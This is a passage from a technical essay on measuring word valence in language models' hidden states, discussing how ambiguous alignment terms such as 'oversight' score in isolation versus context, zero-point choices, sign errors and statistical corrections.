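GloVe has no layers, whereas a language model passes its starting vectors through dozens of them. Each layer contains nonlinear steps, so processing an average gives a different result from averaging the processed values. For example, a step that replaces negative numbers with zero turns the average of −0.30 above into 0. Applied to the two senses separately, the same step gives 0 and 0.4, whose weighted average is 0.12.

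Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured how much this matters for words that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk". They averaged the hidden states for each word in each class and split the result into parts:

$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

The overall mean is $\mu$, $\alpha(i)$ is what word $i$ contributes in both classes, and $\beta(c)$ is what class $c$ contributes for every word. The remainder $\gamma(i,c)$ is specific to word $i$ in class $c$. In six models, the remainder made up less than 1 percent of the word-and-class variation before the first layer and 10 to 24 percent at the last. Context therefore does more than add a fixed "verb" shift to every word. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial language with no such remainder, and many of the nonlinear networks still developed a small remainder.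 They studied grammatical classes, so extending the result to senses such as "mistake" and "supervision" is an inference, though a natural one.

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Where meaning lives*. They recorded hidden states in ten models for each word in three ways: by itself, inside the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and averaged over 50 sentences sampled from web text. At every layer, they used these states to predict 58 properties of the words, including valence. Most of the properties came from human ratings or reaction times. Putting words in context improved prediction for all 58, with a median gain of .112 in the share of variance explained, after a correction for what shuffled ratings would give. This suggests that the state of an isolated word is not just the average over its contexts, because the isolated and averaged states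 would then predict equally well. Prediction from the isolated states also peaked at later layers and varied more from layer to layer.

Tikhomirova and Wulff fitted a new probe for each kind of hidden state, so their results show how much information a linear probe can extract, but not which way a score on one fixed direction would move. Their averaged state also keeps the everyday mixture of meanings, even though each sentence settles which meaning applies, because fifty random sentences containing "oversight" would include the mistake sense about as often as web writers use it.

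Part of the problem may be that a bare word is unusual input. According to *A Psycholinguistic Analysis of BERT's Representations of Compounds* (2023), BERT probably saw very few words out of context in training. In that study, putting "This is a" before a word produced clearly better representations than the word alone, even though the phrase adds almost no information about the word's meaning. Natural sentences produced far better representations still.

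### A word in first position

A bare word is also at or near the start of the input. In a left-to-right model, the first token can attend only to itself, so it gets no information from other tokens. All later tokens can attend to it, and *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes how training turns it into an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning.

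Tokens that act as sinks often also develop extreme values. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that a few tokens acquire values several orders of magnitude above normal in a few entries of the hidden state. In Llama 2 7B, these values appear in the second of 32 layers and disappear in the thirty-first. In the layers between, rescaling the hidden state for the next computation produces nearly the same vector for all of these tokens.

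If the tested word is one of these tokens, its score in the middle layers may depend more on its position than its meaning. As an invented example, suppose one entry is 1,000 and the valence direction, scaled to length 1, has a weight of 0.002 there. That entry alone adds 2 to the score, twice the gap between −0.6 and +0.4. If every bare word gets the same 2, the words keep their ranking, but any score between −2 and 0 becomes positive.

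Many models are designed for text that starts with a marker token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that a model trained with the marker always first forms its sink on the marker, and that the sink disappears if the marker is missing at test time. A model trained without the marker forms a slightly weaker sink on whatever token comes first. The same word in the same model can therefore get different scores depending on whether the script includes the marker.

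### Words that settle the meaning must come first

In most chatbots, the attention formula is what keeps later words out of a word's hidden state. For each token $i$, the model computes how much weight to give every token $j$:

$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right), \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & j \le i \\ -\infty & j > i \end{cases}$$

The first term measures how relevant the tokens are to each other, where $d$ is the length of the vectors being compared. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each entry, then scales the results to sum to 1. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, later tokens get no weight at any layer.

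In "The agency's oversight of the lab improved", the hidden state at "oversight" can reflect the preceding words, "The agency's". If "Oversight" opens the sentence, there are no earlier words to reflect, so a probe at that word returns the bare-word score. A researcher could probe a hundred sentences that open this way and not notice that each one repeats the bare-word test, because the meaning is clear to anyone who reads the full sentence.

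One remedy is to put the informative words first. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) looked at verbs such as "must", which can express an obligation ("you must leave") or a conclusion ("you must be tired"). Left-to-right models did better at telling the senses apart when the input included the preceding utterances. Masked models such as BERT gained less. The paper attributes this difference to the words after the verb, which only masked models can use.

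The other remedy, taking the reading at a later token, is riskier. *RSD* (2026) compared the two positions in GPT-2, using pairs of sentences in which a word had either the same sense or different senses. Same-sense pairs should lie closer together. Reading at the end of the sentence helped for "drive" and "stay" but hurt for "break". At layer 12, the average distance measured at the word itself was .280 for same-sense pairs and .712 for different-sense pairs, but at the final token the order reversed, to .484 and .322. The comparison covers only a few words, some with very few sentences, and the paper calls part of it exploratory. Still, a final token has to represent the whole sentence, so its score no longer measures "oversight" alone.

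A later token may also keep traces of a meaning that the text has ruled out. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) gave nine models texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday" and then asked for the day. In the control texts, Thursday was the day of a dinner. In eight of the models, the odds of "Thursday" over "Monday" were about 1.8 to 10 times higher with the corrected statement than with the control. The test used facts rather than word senses, but a researcher who writes "oversight, meaning supervision and not a mistake" and reads the score at the end may still be measuring some of the "mistake" sense.

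### Words split into pieces

Many alignment terms are rare enough that a tokenizer may split them. If "corrigibility" becomes "cor", "rig" and "ibility" (an invented split), the hidden state at "cor" has no information about the rest of the word. Only the hidden state at the last piece can use all three, which is a reason to probe there. Tikhomirova and Wulff averaged the hidden states across the pieces, which includes states from before the word was complete.

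Even at the last piece, the model needs several layers to put the word together. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied this process by artificially splitting words that have their own token, so that the intact word could serve as a reference. They measured the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the last piece and that of the intact word, near the end of the model, and called it canonicity. In Llama 2 7B, canonicity reached .91 for "poor" split into "po" and "or", but only .48 for "error" split into "err" and "or". How well the model reassembles a word affects its predictions. After "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted continuations such as "technology", as it would after "advanced". After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of a new word.

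To find where a model combines a word's pieces, Busigin and Pinter copied parts of the computation from a successful split into a failed one. They found that in layer 1 (counting from zero), attention carries a weak signal from the first piece to the last, and the feed-forward part of the layer, which works on one token at a time, then combines that signal with the last piece. Two-piece words were mostly complete by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6. Across twelve models, the process took between one and ten layers, depending mainly on how the model encodes word order. A valence score read before the pieces are combined may describe a fragment instead of the whole word.

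They also built a probe, using the same difference-of-means method as many valence directions. It predicts whether a split word's hidden state will end up close to that of the intact word, rather than the word's valence, and was built by comparing the fifth of words with the highest canonicity to the fifth with the lowest. They report AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure, where .5 is guessing. At layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, a direction fitted on isolated words scored .94 on other isolated words. The same direction scored .91 on new words in Wikipedia sentences, close to the .97 of a direction fitted on sentences. In deeper layers, the isolated-word direction scored well below the one fitted on sentences.

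Busigin and Pinter's explanation for the .91 gives a reason to doubt bare-word tests. At layer 2, little context has reached the word, so its hidden state in a sentence still resembles its state alone, and the direction transfers. The transfer weakens in later layers as context accumulates, and those are the layers in which a sentence could turn "oversight" from a mistake into supervision. Whether a valence direction follows the same pattern is an open question. The study also covers only words that normally have a single token, so its findings may not hold for "corrigibility".

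### Post-training can change the default meaning

The share of each sense comes from the training text, but post-training can apparently change which sense a model defaults to. Post-training is the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) studied "black" and "white", which can name colours or races, in Llama 3 models before and after post-training.

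The study used 9,232 prompts in two styles. Explicit prompts had the model rate its agreement with statements such as "black" is related to "revolver". Implicit prompts had it match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", without specifying colour or race. In the 70-billion-parameter model, post-training cut agreement with the explicit stereotypes from 49.6 to 8.1 percent. On the implicit prompts, it raised the rate at which the model matched "black" with the negative words from 64.1 to 91.4 percent. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, the rate after post-training was 38.5 percent. When the prompt specified colours, the rate was 93.6 percent, almost the same as with no clarification.

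In the 8-billion-parameter models, the researchers tested which meaning the hidden states carried by copying the states for "black" and "white" from these prompts into a question about whether a masked word refers to race or color. They measured how much the copied state raised the probability of each answer, then subtracted the change for "race" from the change for "color". The resulting score is positive when the state carries the color meaning and negative when it carries the racial one.

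| Where the hidden state came from | After post-training | Before post-training |
|---|---|---|
| "Black"/"white", implicit prompt | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| "Black"/"white", explicit prompt | 0.005 | −0.051 |
| Names, implicit prompt | −0.345 | −0.038 |
| Stated to be colours, implicit prompt | 0.189 | −0.022 |

After post-training, the ambiguous words read as colours about as strongly as words the prompt had labelled as colours. The explicit prompts removed this bias towards colour but didn't produce a clear reading as race. The earlier model's scores are harder to interpret. The paper takes the near-zero scores to mean that the model represents both meanings, but names and labelled colours also got nearly identical scores. The method may not work well in a model not yet trained to answer questions.

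Another experiment supports the claim that which meaning of a word the model uses affects its behaviour. Copying states for "black" and "white" from the text "Race: black and white" into the implicit prompts reduced stereotyped matches from 97.3 to 71.2 percent.

*Aligned but Blind* uses ambiguous texts rather than bare words, and its score measures race versus colour rather than valence. But the default meaning of "oversight" could shift in the same way. If post-training included many documents about AI safety, it might increase the weight of the supervision sense, and the bare-word score would rise. A researcher comparing the model before and after could wrongly conclude that it now represents supervision more favourably, when only the word's default meaning had changed.

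### What agreement with rating lists certifies

Researchers usually defend a valence direction by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings of words. But the raters judged each word alone, by its first or predominant meaning. If they took "oversight" to mean a mistake, a direction that scored it as supervision would count as slightly less accurate than one that scored it as a mistake. The correlation is therefore higher when scores follow everyday meanings, and a high value is no evidence that a score reflects a specialist sense.

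Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) report such correlations in one of the largest comparisons, *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. They built a valence direction for Llama 3.1 8B from Reddit comments labelled with emotions and used it to score 44,728 isolated words from Mohammad's list. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* instead scored emotion vectors built from stories, as Hollowell did.

| Study | What it scored | Highest correlation with rated valence |
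|---|---|---|
| Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues | Isolated words | .87 |
| *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* | Isolated words | .71 |
| Hollowell | Emotion vectors from stories | .78 |
| *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* | Emotion vectors from stories | .76 (Apertus), .83 (Gemma) |

The argument applies fully to the studies in the first two rows. The studies in the other two rows used text in context, but their targets were ratings of emotion words such as "joy" and "grief", whose everyday and technical meanings hardly differ. None of the four studies tested a word whose specialist sense has the opposite valence from its everyday one.

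A correlation over a whole list also couldn't reveal a problem with a handful of words. If 50 alignment terms had a different sense from the one a safety researcher means, they would make up about 0.1 percent of the 44,728 words, and scoring them in either sense would barely change the correlation of .71.

The .71 correlation is also too weak to predict individual words reliably, since the direction accounts for about half of the variation in ratings ($.71^2 \approx .50$). If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, a word that people rate half a standard deviation above average has about a 31 percent chance of scoring below average in the model. Many alignment terms probably have ratings near the average, where the sign of a word's score is least reliable.

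Correlation also doesn't depend on where zero lies. Adding 0.5 to every score in a model would leave the correlation unchanged but turn a −0.2 into a +0.3. Real ratings can differ in similar ways. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024) compared GPT-4o's valence estimates for 13,914 words with those of Warriner and colleagues and found that the values were distributed quite differently despite a high correlation.

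Some studies offer evidence beyond the word lists. When Sun, Yan and colleagues steered Llama along their valence direction, the rated valence of its answers rose by as much as 0.75 and fell by as much as 0.73 on a five-point scale, so the direction affects the tone of whole passages. *RPAM* (2026), which measures associations through a model's outputs, checked its valence scores against a word list. It also checked them against combinations of five words and the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, with good results on both. These tests make it more plausible that the measurements track pleasantness in general, but they still use ordinary language, where a word's everyday sense is usually the right one.

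A sound valence direction may read any sense of a word correctly once the hidden state represents that sense. If so, the error on a bare "oversight" comes from the input, because the hidden state still contains the mistake sense. This explanation is weaker for directions fitted on isolated words, like that of Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues, since Busigin and Pinter's direction lost accuracy on running text in the layers where context builds up. The explanation also assumes that one direction works at every layer. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, the valence directions derived from Apertus's own stories at different layers had cosine similarities of at most .49 in absolute value, so a direction that agrees with human ratings at one layer may measure something else at the next.

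## What counts as a change of sign

A valence score is positive or negative only relative to a zero point, and hidden states have no built-in zero point. Similarly, a temperature of 20 degrees Fahrenheit is about −7 degrees Celsius because the two scales set zero at different temperatures.

The projection formula puts zero at a hidden state whose entries are all zero. No real text produces that state, and there is no reason to think it is emotionally neutral. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes the general point that reading a property along a direction may also require a constant term. A researcher can supply one by choosing a reference point $c$ and measuring from there:

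$$s_c(w) = \frac{(h_w - c) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Measuring scores from the midpoint between the positive and negative averages subtracts the same number from every score, which can change signs. In the toy model behind the invented scores for "oversight", the positive and negative averages score 3.6 and −1.4, so their midpoint is 1.1. Measured from that midpoint, "oversight" scores −1.5 alone and −0.8 in the passage about supervision. Its score still rises by 0.7 but no longer changes sign.

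### Choosing a zero point

The midpoint of the positive and negative training material is easy to compute, but it depends on how intense the material on each side is. If Berg and Kaiser had replaced weariness, one of their negative states, with terror, the negative average would probably have been more negative and the midpoint would have shifted the same way, so some mildly unpleasant words would count as positive. A midpoint computed from passages may also be wrong for bare words, because their hidden states can differ from those of running text for reasons unrelated to meaning.

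Using the vocabulary's average score as zero avoids that mismatch, as long as every word goes through the same bare-word test. A positive score then means "more pleasant than the average word on this list". But the scores must add up to zero, so some words will come out negative even on a list of compliments. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) used a similar zero for emotions in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*. For each of eight emotions, they averaged hidden states over Reddit comments labelled with that emotion, then measured the result against the mean of the other seven. The comparison was somewhat balanced because four of the emotions were positive and four negative, but a list of AI safety terms isn't necessarily balanced in this way.

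Neutral text seems the natural choice for setting the zero point, and several recent studies of emotion directions include some. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* used 40 neutral stories per collection, and Khan and colleagues used 12,810 Reddit comments. Both studies, like Berg and Kaiser's, used this text to clean their directions. The average neutral text can still score well above or below zero on a cleaned direction, so a researcher has to compute that score and subtract it separately.

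The zero point also depends on which texts are counted as neutral. Khan and colleagues took their neutral comments from GoEmotions, but five chat models classified most of the neutral comments in that collection as positive or negative, usually negative. If a model's hidden states also represent these comments as negative, a zero point based on them will be too far toward the negative side, and too many words will be measured as positive.

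A rating scale has a labelled midpoint, but a model's ratings may not be centred on it. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked nine chat models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). When each amount had its own prompt, most of the models used the two halves of the scale unequally. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at about +50 and large losses at about −26, so the halfway point between them was about +12. The sign of a +5 rating would then depend on whether it was measured from the scale's midpoint or from this halfway point.

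The imbalance also depended on the prompt. When Marks and Vollberg had two of the models rate all the amounts together, the ratings became nearly proportional to the money. The gap between gains and losses disappeared in one model and reversed slightly in the other. Gains and losses have obvious signs, but an item near the middle of the scale could change sign because of what else is in the prompt.

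Researchers who study human wellbeing have a similar problem. They need to know where wellbeing is neither positive nor negative in order to put a value on extending a life. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) discusses where that point lies.

### Which end of a direction is positive

The valence axis built from nine emotion categories has no built-in positive end. Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, wrote one short story for each of nine categories: anger, disgust, fear, sadness, amusement, joy, inspiration, tenderness and neutral. They generated 50 paraphrases of each story and averaged the hidden states at the last token. The axis is the first principal component of the nine averages $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_9$, the direction of greatest spread around their mean $\bar\mu$:

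$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \sum_{i=1}^{9} \big((\mu_i - \bar\mu) \cdot v\big)^2$$

Replacing $v$ with $-v$ changes the sign of every term inside the square, and squaring removes the change. The two directions are exactly tied, so which one the software returns is arbitrary. Radwan and colleagues orient the axis so that joy is positive. In the model Qwen3-4B, the resulting axis separated positive from negative film reviews with an AUROC of .832. Reversing the axis would give an AUROC of .168 and reverse the sign of every word's score measured from the same zero.

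Checking only that joy falls on the positive side is a weak test of an axis. *Nine Emotion Centroids* applied the same method to recordings of brain activity from people watching emotional videos, and joy and fear both fell on the positive side of a direction the paper describes as closer to arousal than to valence. For the sign of its classifiers, the paper instead requires positive examples to score higher on average than negative ones. Even this requirement can't give a meaningful sign to a direction that doesn't track valence. When single emotion words replaced the longer texts used to build the axis in Llama 3, its AUROC on film reviews fell to .50, so neither end was the positive one.

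Removing a direction from the hidden states doesn't show which end is positive either, because the operation replaces $h$ with $h - (h \cdot v)v$, which gives the same result for $v$ and $-v$. It can still show that the direction matters for sentiment. In three models, removing the nine-emotion axis lowered sentiment classification accuracy by 5.5 to 37.2 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points. This is good evidence that the axis carries sentiment.

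A researcher who compares layers has to orient the valence direction the same way at each one. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* reports cosine similarities of up to ±.55 between the valence directions of neighbouring layers in Gemma-4-E4B. A negative similarity can arise just because the method returned a direction pointing toward positive valence at one layer and negative valence at the other. A word's score would then seem to change sign between them.

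Orienting the axis still doesn't set its zero. *Nine Emotion Centroids* centres the nine averages to find the axis, but gives new texts their raw projection $s$. To turn that into a judgement, it fits a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$ to labelled examples:

$$P(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}}$$

The classifier switches from negative to positive at $s = -b/a$. Because $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the labels, this zero point could shift if the collection had a different share of positive examples.

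### A false flip for "shutdown"

A single zero point isn't enough to compare a bare word with the same word in a sentence, because the sentence can shift the score of any word placed in it. Suppose, with invented figures, that "shutdown" scores −0.2 alone and +0.1 in a sentence. Running a set of control words through the same two tests would help show how much of that change comes from the sentence itself.

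| | Alone | In the frame |
|---|---|---|
| "Shutdown" | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Control words, average | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Difference | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The raw score changes sign, but the frame raised the control words by the same 0.3. Relative to them, "shutdown" hasn't moved. The general formula subtracts the average score of the control words in the same frame:

$$d(w,f) = s(w,f) - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} s(c,f)$$

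Here $w$ is the tested word, $f$ is the frame and $C$ is the set of control words. The bare-word test counts as a frame with nothing in it. To see what the subtraction removes, split each score into parts, as Houghton and colleagues did with hidden states:

$$s(w,f) = m + a_w + b_f + g_{wf}$$

Here $m$ is the overall mean, $a_w$ is the word's contribution, $b_f$ is the frame's contribution, and $g_{wf}$ is the remainder specific to this word in this frame. Subtracting the control average cancels $m$ and $b_f$, and comparing two frames then cancels $a_w$. A change of meaning would appear in what remains, which is the difference between how the frames affect "shutdown" and how they affect the controls.

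The subtraction can also reveal a change of sign that does not appear in the raw scores. If "shutdown" scored +0.1 in both tests while the controls rose from −0.1 to +0.4, the difference would fall from +0.2 to −0.3.

The sign of $d$ still depends on the control words. A value of −0.3 means that "shutdown" is less pleasant than the controls, which may themselves be pleasant. Suppose $d$ rises from −0.3 to +0.1 with one set of controls. With another set that scores 0.2 higher in both tests, it rises from −0.5 to −0.1 and stays negative. The shift is 0.4 with both sets, so the size of a shift is more robust to the choice of controls than a change of sign is.

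Some researchers may prefer to subtract the average of every word tested, including the target. With ten words in total, this multiplies $d$ by 0.9 and cannot change its sign. Separate measurements are needed to determine how much real frames change scores and whether neutral frames change them less.

### How often noise changes a sign

A score near zero can change sign by chance, even when the zero point is well chosen. The noise comes from choices that should not affect the result, such as the exact wording of a frame or the sample of passages used to estimate the valence direction. Running the model again on the same text adds almost no noise, because it produces essentially the same hidden states.

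Suppose each reading equals the true score plus an error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the true score is $0.5\sigma$ above zero. A reading has the wrong sign if its error is below $-0.5\sigma$. With $\Phi$ the cumulative bell curve, the probability is

$$p = \Phi(-0.5) \approx 0.309$$

Two independent readings have different signs if exactly one of them is wrong. Either one could be the wrong one, so the two cases add up:

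$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p) = 2 \times 0.309 \times 0.691 \approx 0.427$$

The signs disagree about 43 percent of the time although nothing about the word has changed. The rate falls quickly as the true score moves away from zero:

| Distance of the true score from zero | One reading has the wrong sign | Two readings disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50% |
| 0.5σ | 31% | 43% |
| 1σ | 16% | 27% |
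| 1.5σ | 7% | 12% |
| 2σ | 2% | 4% |

These rates assume independent errors. If both readings use the same valence direction, they share its errors and will agree more often, including when both are wrong. Two matching signs are therefore weak evidence that the sign is right. If the true score is exactly zero and the errors have correlation $\rho$, the signs disagree with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$, which is one half when $\rho = 0$ and one third when $\rho = 0.5$.

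Sign errors occur even with plainly emotional text. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) compared the valence of models' responses to good or bad news with the valence of their responses to an altered version of each prompt. The difference had the correct sign for 79 to 95 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the kind of news. A single word such as "oversight" provides much less information about the intended sentiment.

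### Reversal, one-sided shift or undetermined result

If we check only whether the raw sign changed, we count −0.01 the same as −0.5. With confidence intervals, we can distinguish three results. The invented examples below use 95 percent intervals for the difference from control words and assume independent errors.

| Result | Alone | In context | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | −0.3 (−0.5 to −0.1) | +0.2 (+0.1 to +0.3) | +0.5 (+0.28 to +0.72) |
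| Shift on one side of zero | −0.5 (−0.6 to −0.4) | −0.2 (−0.3 to −0.1) | +0.3 (+0.16 to +0.44) |
| Undetermined | −0.2 (−0.5 to +0.1) | +0.1 (−0.2 to +0.4) | +0.3 (−0.12 to +0.72) |

A change counts as a reversal if the interval for one score, in isolation or in context, lies entirely below zero and the interval for the other lies entirely above it. It counts as a shift on one side if both intervals lie on the same side of zero and the interval for the difference between the scores excludes zero. The result is undetermined if the raw scores differ in sign but the data are compatible with a reversal, a smaller shift or no shift.

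A word's score can clearly shift between isolation and context even when its sign in context is uncertain. If the score moves from −0.4 in isolation (−0.5 to −0.3) to +0.1 in context (−0.1 to +0.3), the interval for the shift runs from +0.28 to +0.72. Context has made the score more positive, but the word in context could be slightly negative, neutral or slightly positive. Researchers can call it neutral only if the interval for its score in context fits inside a band around zero, such as ±0.1, that they chose before seeing the result.

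The intervals must also include uncertainty about the controls. If the scores of five control words have a standard deviation of 0.3, their average has a standard error of $0.3/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.13$, which is large compared with a score of −0.2. Using the same controls in both tests makes the estimate of the shift more precise, because part of this error cancels.

Some tests force a choice between positive and negative, so they cannot return an undetermined result. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked about their preferences. These answers, which a forced choice would hide, made up 48.2 to 100 percent of responses, depending on the model. A model forced to call "oversight" good or bad could give opposite answers in isolation and in context when it would otherwise have answered neutrally both times.

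### Picking the most striking words

Testing many words and reporting the biggest flips makes the noise problem much worse. If 1,000 words all have true scores $0.5\sigma$ below zero, both alone and in context, about 427 of them will show a raw change of sign, by the calculation above. The largest upward shift will typically be about $4.6\sigma$, with that word scoring roughly $-2.8\sigma$ alone and $+1.8\sigma$ in context. This shift is due entirely to measurement error, even though it looks like an excellent example of a word whose sentiment was misread in isolation and corrected in context.

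Requiring both intervals to exclude zero on opposite sides removes nearly all of these cases. With one reading per test, about one word in a thousand would still pass by chance. On a list of 107,083 words, the number Kriegmair and Wulff covered, that would be about a hundred false reversals, so a table of convincing examples could consist entirely of them.

The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Khan and colleagues applied the Holm correction to eight comparisons. It ranks the results from smallest to largest p-value, which is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. The smallest p-value must be below .05/8, the next below .05/7, and so on until one fails.

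Khan and colleagues tested whether removing emotion directions hurt sentiment classification more than removing random ones. On tweets, the extra loss was 2.39 percentage points in the smaller of two Qwen models and 1.10 in the larger. On film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points. They repeated each test with cleaned directions, giving four effects per dataset. Only the four effects on tweets remained significant after the correction.

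A correction for multiple comparisons works only if it counts every comparison the researcher tried. Someone who tests 50 words at ten layers with four different zero points has made 2,000 comparisons, even if the published example uses one word at one layer. Retesting the chosen words on new text is simpler. If a flip came from noise, the new measurements will on average show no shift.

### The zero point of the AI wellbeing study

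*AI Wellbeing* (2026), a study by the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, connects its zero point to how models behave. It measures "functional wellbeing", which Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues explain in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) as behaviour that would indicate good or bad welfare in a being with clear moral status. The Center's researchers tested 56 models and took no position on whether the models are conscious, according to its *New Research on AI Wellbeing*.

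*AI "Euphorics" Experiments* (2026), a guide to the study, describes how the researchers gave models pairs of experiences to choose between. The experiences included helping a user write a medical school acceptance letter and helping a user fabricate an insurance claim. The researchers then used the choices to fit a utility for each experience, a number for how strongly the model prefers it.

Choices between pairs cannot determine a zero by themselves. In a standard model of such choices, each experience has a utility $\mu$ and a noise level $\sigma$, and the probability of choosing A over B is

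$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Predictions depend only on the differences between utilities, so adding 5 to every utility changes none of them. To fix a zero point, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) sets the utility of "no change" to zero, and *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) does the same for buying nothing. Both conventions are sensible, but the researchers chose where to put zero.

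*AI Wellbeing* reports a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones, and supports it with behavioural evidence. When models were given a tool for ending the conversation, they used it significantly more often in strongly negative conversations, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Leaving is a meaningful reference point because the model can either continue the conversation or stop it.

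Scores close to zero can still change sign if the zero point moves slightly. On the Center for AI Safety's scale, legal and compliance tasks score +0.13 and nonsensical input scores −0.04. Lowering the zero point by 0.05 would make nonsensical input positive. Attempts to get around the model's safety rules (jailbreaks) score −1.63 and would stay negative under any small adjustment. The study's overall index is the share of interactions that are not confidently negative, so uncertain cases count in the model's favour. A noisier measurement could therefore raise the index without any change in the underlying utilities.

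These scores describe whole interactions, and the check on them has no direct equivalent for a single word. A model can end a conversation about oversight, but its decision would also reflect the request and the user's tone. The zero doesn't carry over to hidden states, because no known point along a valence direction corresponds to a utility of zero. Jhaveri and colleagues note that the study's measures of wellbeing agree more closely in larger models. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't identify that point, since two perfectly correlated measures can have different zeros.

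A researcher working with words could still borrow the idea of anchoring zero to something outside the scores. For example, people could judge whether sentences present oversight favourably or unfavourably, and the researcher could set zero at the score where their judgements switch.

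## Context that settles the meaning and context that adds its own sentiment

A score measured in context can reflect the sentiment of surrounding words, so it isn't automatically more accurate than a bare-word score. Suppose "oversight" scores −0.30 alone and +0.4 in "To keep people safe, the plant relies on oversight" (invented figures). The sentence makes it clear that the word means supervision, but the hidden state at "oversight" may also have picked up some positive sentiment from "safe". In "Oversight keeps people safe", "safe" comes too late to affect a left-to-right model's score at "oversight", but it would affect a score taken at the end of the sentence.

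A sentence can therefore change a word's score in two ways. It can make one meaning of the word more likely than the others. It can also pull the score toward the tone of the surrounding words, whatever the word itself means.

Either effect can occur without the other. "The committee's task is oversight" and "The second comma was an oversight" select different senses, though neither contains an emotional word. Replacing "glorious" with "miserable" in "On a glorious morning, the committee discussed regulatory oversight" reverses the mood, but "regulatory" fixes the same sense in both versions. If the scores for "oversight" differ between these versions, the change of adjective is the cause, so the difference isn't evidence about the sentiment of the supervision sense.

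A simple model adds the two effects:

$$s(w,f) = \sum_k P(k \mid w,f)\,s_k + \ell_f$$

Here $P(k \mid w,f)$ is the probability of sense $k$ for word $w$ in frame $f$, $s_k$ is the score of that sense, and $\ell_f$ is the sentiment the frame adds. Suppose "oversight" has the earlier invented scores of −0.6 for the mistake sense and +0.4 for the supervision sense, with a 70 percent chance of the mistake sense when the word is alone. A frame that selects supervision and adds nothing gives +0.4. A frame that leaves the senses at 70 and 30 percent but adds +0.7 gives −0.30 + 0.7, which is also +0.4. We can tell these cases apart with a control word that has a single neutral meaning, which would score 0 in the first frame and +0.7 in the second.

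Researchers have used five main kinds of context, which differ in how much of each effect they produce.

| Context | Does it select a sense? | What sentiment does it lend? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | None |
| Neutral frame, such as "This is ___" | Sometimes, through grammar | Little, if the frame really is neutral |
| Definition | Yes, though the usual meaning can persist | That of the defining words |
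| One sentence from real text | Usually | That of the sentence and its topic |
| Average over many such sentences | No, the everyday mixture remains | That of the word's usual surroundings |

### Neutral frames

Neutral frames come from research on social bias. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) put each test word into short frames such as "This is a ___", "___ is here" and "___ are things" so that they could apply the word embedding association test to models that represent whole sentences. They called these frames semantically bleached, and hoped to measure a model's associations with the word itself rather than with the contexts where it usually appears in training data.

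The frames changed the results considerably. One test measures whether a model associates flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. Its effect size is the difference between the two groups' average associations, divided by the standard deviation across all the words. The effect size rose from 0.22 for bare words to 0.62 in the frames for BERT, and from 0.20 to 0.81 for GPT. Another test measures whether BERT associates competence more with men's or women's names. Its effect size went from −0.81 for bare words to +0.39 in the frames, but neither value was statistically significant at the 1 percent level, so the change of sign can't be counted as a reversal.

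May and colleagues doubted that their frames were neutral. They expected a test that contrasts maths with art to give about the same result as one that contrasts science with art. But for BERT, the sentence versions gave p-values of 0.00001 and 0.14. They suggest that the frames may carry more meaning than intended and interact with the words put into them, or that cosine similarity may be a poor measure for these models.

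In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues drew 20 random sets of ten professions for each gender stereotype and computed gender-bias scores for these sets in nine supposedly neutral frames. Many of the correlations between frames were weak, and some were negative. Even "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there", which contain the same words, had a slight negative correlation. If the frames added nothing, the sets that looked most biased in one frame should also have looked most biased in the others.

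Delobelle and colleagues also measured how much each frame changes which words the model expects in the blank. They compared each frame $f$ with a reference frame $f_1$, "This is the ___", using relative entropy:

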